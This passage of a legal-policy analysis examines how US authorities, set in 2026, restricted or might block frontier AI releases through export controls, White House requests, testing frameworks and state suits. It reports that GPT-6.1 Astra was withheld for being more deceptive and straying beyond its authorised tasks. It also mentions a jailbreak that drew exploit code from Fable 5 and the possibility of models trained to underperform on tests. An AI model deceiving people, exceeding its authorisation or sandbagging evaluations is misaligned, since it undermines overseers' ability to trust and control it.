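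False advertising has little protection, though an order against a false safety claim would usually leave the model alone.

A judge can also allow a prior restraint because publication would be dangerous. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. A judge might also block the release of a model that could really help people make weapons, but the 1979 case was about national security. An FTC lawyer who had to argue for the block as consumer protection would have a much weaker case.

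### Whether Congress has given the FTC this power

The company would also argue that a power this large needs clear authorization from Congress, as in West Virginia v. EPA. It could also cite a 2000 case in which the Supreme Court held that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes under its general power over drugs and devices, partly because Congress had passed several tobacco laws without giving the agency that authority. (Congress did so in 2009.) Congress has similarly debated many AI bills without giving the FTC the job of approving models.

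The FTC has beaten a version of this argument before. When it sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into the company's computers, Wyndham argued that Congress would not have passed narrower data security laws if the FTC already had general authority over data security. The Third Circuit disagreed. The FTC could also argue that Congress gave it the power to act in advance, because Section 13(b) expressly allows it to stop a violation that is about to happen.

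That reply answers only part of the objection, because Congress clearly allowed the FTC to stop an unfair practice before it starts but did not clearly say that releasing a powerful AI model could be one. However, the Supreme Court has mostly required clear language from Congress when an agency made a rule for a whole industry, and a lawsuit over one faulty agent would not make such a rule.

Officials would weaken the FTC's case if they described the lawsuit as part of a policy of deciding which models reach the public. The company's lawyers would quote them, probably including Clayton's "yes, absolutely", to show that the agency was claiming a power to license AI. His remark might therefore help scare a company into settling but make the case harder to win if the company fought it.

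## Other government powers that have held back AI models

By the time Clayton went on CNBC, the Trump administration had already forced two leading AI models off the market and slowed the launch of a third. The Commerce Department stopped the first two with export controls, the laws that keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. White House officials slowed the third by asking its developer to wait. The administration did not use the FTC or ask a judge in any of these cases. Kratsios was probably referring to them when he said in September that the government had used its existing tools before.

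### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use for defending computer systems.

At 5:21pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to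 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

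The administration described the problem as more serious and the company as uncooperative. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former AI czar, who said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls as a last resort after it refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness".

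Anthropic seems to have the stronger case on the technical question. It says the Commerce Department's own testers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. It is harder to judge from outside whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. If it did, officials had some reason to worry about how it would handle a worse one.

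### Whether using a model is an export

Export law covers some software and technical information as well as physical goods. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

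The Commerce Department cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for the ban, which also covered Canadian civilians.

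A more serious problem for the department is that people who use Fable never receive the model. They send it a question over the internet and get an answer, while the weights stay on computers Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

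The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, finds this reply weak. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the country does not cover finished programs.

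Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a particular answer could count as controlled technology if somebody needed it to build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models themselves, regardless of use. The department's legal case is strongest for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who can access the weights, and much weaker for restricting ordinary customers.

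### How a company can fight an export order

The department did not have to prove any of this to a judge first. Wilfully breaking an export control carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison, so a company will nearly always obey the letter and argue afterwards. The FTC, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before it can make an unwilling company wait.

Challenging an export control decision after it is made is also hard, because Congress exempted these decisions from the main statute under which companies sue federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win just by showing that it weighed the evidence badly.

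One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order, though Anthropic itself did not. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction. The company argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on its legal theory has come to light. Judges often dismiss a case once the disputed order has ended, so the theory may remain untested until the department uses it again.

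Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after a dispute about military uses of AI. In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The label concerned government business and did not keep any model from the public. A company can therefore win a retaliation claim against the government, but this ruling came about six months after the dispute began, which is a long time compared with how long a model remains a leading one.

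### How the controls ended

On 26 June the department let a set of trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable was available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

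In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the department set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

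This was much like an FTC settlement, except that the FTC has to publish its consent orders and a company accused of breaking one can defend itself in court, whereas a letter could cause Anthropic to lose its models again.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that such letters do not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. When a congresswoman asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

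Export controls are a poor substitute for the FTC when the danger is to consumers. They apply because a foreigner might get the technology, which seems unlikely to cover a chatbot that encourages Americans to kill themselves. Their effect on Fable also depended on Anthropic's inability to identify foreigners. A developer that checks passports could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans, and since June every leading developer has had a reason to build such a check. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so a letter sent after a company had published its model's weights would probably have little effect.

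### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

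OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

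The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a wide launch in early July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

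No statute required OpenAI to wait, and officials are not known to have cited one. A court would have had little to review because the company had consented. But two weeks earlier the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models on a Friday evening, so OpenAI could hardly have felt free to refuse even a polite request.

This is the best evidence for taking Clayton's remark seriously as a threat. The FTC might get a similar delay by asking for one, particularly now that its chairman helps run the task force. But after a refusal, the Commerce Department could have sent a letter that took effect the same day, while the FTC could only have sued.

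### The voluntary testing framework

The administration had planned a calmer approach to new models. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order followed alarm over an earlier version of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April but withheld from the public because it could help hackers. In May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, although some officials wanted the government to have early access to new models without the power to block them.

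The order is closer to what those officials wanted. It told agencies to design a classified test of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose trusted partners who will get the model early. Under the order's text, the 30 days come before those partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. News reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release.

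The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the disclaimer covers only the section that sets up the framework, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The letter to Anthropic didn't break the order, at least on a literal reading, because the Commerce Department relied on export law.

Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still secret, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, because a developer who knew the exact hacking problems could train a model to do badly on them and escape the extra scrutiny. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing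 how long a review takes or what happens when a company and the testers disagree.

Much depends on the testers, who work at a small Commerce Department centre called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it to fit the term "super intelligence". Kessler told Congress that this centre, rather than his own bureau, does the technical assessments. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

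Informal reporting may be innocent, since the White House routinely coordinates agencies and would want to hear quickly about a dangerous model. But an order to withdraw a model may depend on the centre's technical finding, which would be hard for a company to challenge in court. If the White House could influence that finding, the company and the public would have much less reason to trust it. The FTC would at least have to present its experts to a judge, and the company's lawyers could question them.

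### Whether this is licensing by another name

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now licenses leading models in all but name. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy there, writes that the president in effect decides what standards these models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but the export order, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together do. Companies comply with the "voluntary" part because they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

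He worries most about favouritism. With no public rules, an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. In October, Conner added in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may also share them with foreign governments.

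The administration says that developers take part by choice and that the order against Anthropic was an exceptional response to a specific danger. By this account, the government has no general power over releases and has not sought one. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releasing models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Part of the dispute is about the word "licensing". The June letter imposed a licence requirement, so Conner is right about Fable and Mythos. It is less certain that the word describes the whole industry. Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until somebody approves it, and there is no public evidence that developers have needed approval for every leading model since July. The framework may contain such evidence, which is one more reason to publish it.

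Kessler himself gave the best support for Conner. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path. Enforcing the programme this way makes it voluntary only in a limited sense.

Conner accepts that the June order may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic also said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. Neither proposes using a general consumer protection law for this.

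### Lawsuits by states and nonprofits

Some plaintiffs outside the federal government are asking judges for orders that resemble what Clayton described. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* says the suit accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence.

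This goes further than the release ban the CNBC host asked about, because it also covers development. A judge might find that hard to justify, since the alleged harm came from chatbots talking to teenagers, and the company could address that without changing how it trains new models. The demand for outside guardrails is easier to defend. OpenAI might argue that an order is unnecessary because it has already promised in the accord to hire an external auditor, but a promise to a president does not bind the company the way an injunction would.

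Florida's consumer protection statute requires judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5. If the state relies on that statute, a win would help the FTC, while a loss would suggest that similar FTC claims could fail. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October are also using their own consumer protection laws. Such laws generally let an attorney general ask for an injunction, and many allow fines for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot get. State attorneys general don't answer to Trump, so he cannot order them to drop the suit. The suit had not visibly slowed OpenAI by early December. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of the filing.

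In the most ambitious case, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. According to the Claims Journal report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

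California's Unfair Competition Law is better suited than Section 5 to blocking a model's release. It lets a judge stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so plaintiffs can sue before a release. California courts also have not settled on one test of unfairness in consumer cases. Some use the FTC's test, but others only weigh the harm against the benefits, and under that test a plaintiff might not have to show that a catastrophe is "likely".

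The nonprofits still have a difficult case. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let an association of doctors meet that requirement by counting the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, and Public Citizen could try the same argument. The bigger obstacle is that California judges can decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and whether five of the country's leading AI developers should stop work is a very complicated one. The case was three weeks old at the start of December, and nothing suggests that any of the companies had paused work because of it.

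### What the state AI laws require

Three states have passed laws aimed at leading AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

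None of the three appears to let a state block a release because a model is dangerous. Lawmakers left that power out deliberately in at least two of them. In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask for an injunction, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar ban on deployment in 2025, but the governor negotiated its removal from the final law.

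These laws could still help another authority, such as the FTC, stop a release. An incident report might give the FTC the evidence of past harm that it would need in court, and would arrive within days or weeks rather than after months of argument over documents. But the laws' history slightly weakens the FTC's legal position, because legislators in two large states thought they needed a new law to keep dangerous models off the market. That makes it less plausible that a general ban on unfair practices already allowed this.

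### The model OpenAI shelved by itself

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back, with no known order or request from the government. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

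The public never got GPT-6.1 Astra in the meantime, whereas the government's action kept Fable from users for less than three weeks. A developer can stop a model for any reason, on evidence no court would accept, and nobody can sue to force a release. It also usually learns of a problem first. The weakness is that the developer also decides when its concerns have been resolved.

### How these powers compare with the FTC's

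| Power | Speed | Legal footing | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Hours | New and doubtful for people who use a model remotely, better for access to the weights | Took Fable 5 off the market from 12 June to 1 July, and Mythos 5 from all users until 26 June |
| White House request | Immediate if the company agrees | None, so the company can legally refuse | Limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days |
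| Voluntary testing framework | Up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model | Executive order that gives no power to compel | No publicly known case of a blocked model, but the terms are secret |
| Suits by state attorneys general | Days for an emergency order, otherwise months or years | State consumer protection laws, often similar to Section 5 | No release known to have been stopped |
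| Suit by Public Citizen and others | Probably months or years | California law reaches planned conduct, but the request is extremely broad | No release known to have been stopped |
| State AI laws | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Clear, but limited to matters such as disclosure, audits and fines | No release blocked, and no apparent power to block one |
| FTC lawsuit | Days for a restraining order, weeks or months for a preliminary injunction | Clear power to ask a judge, but untested against an unreleased AI model | No AI model known to have been stopped before release |
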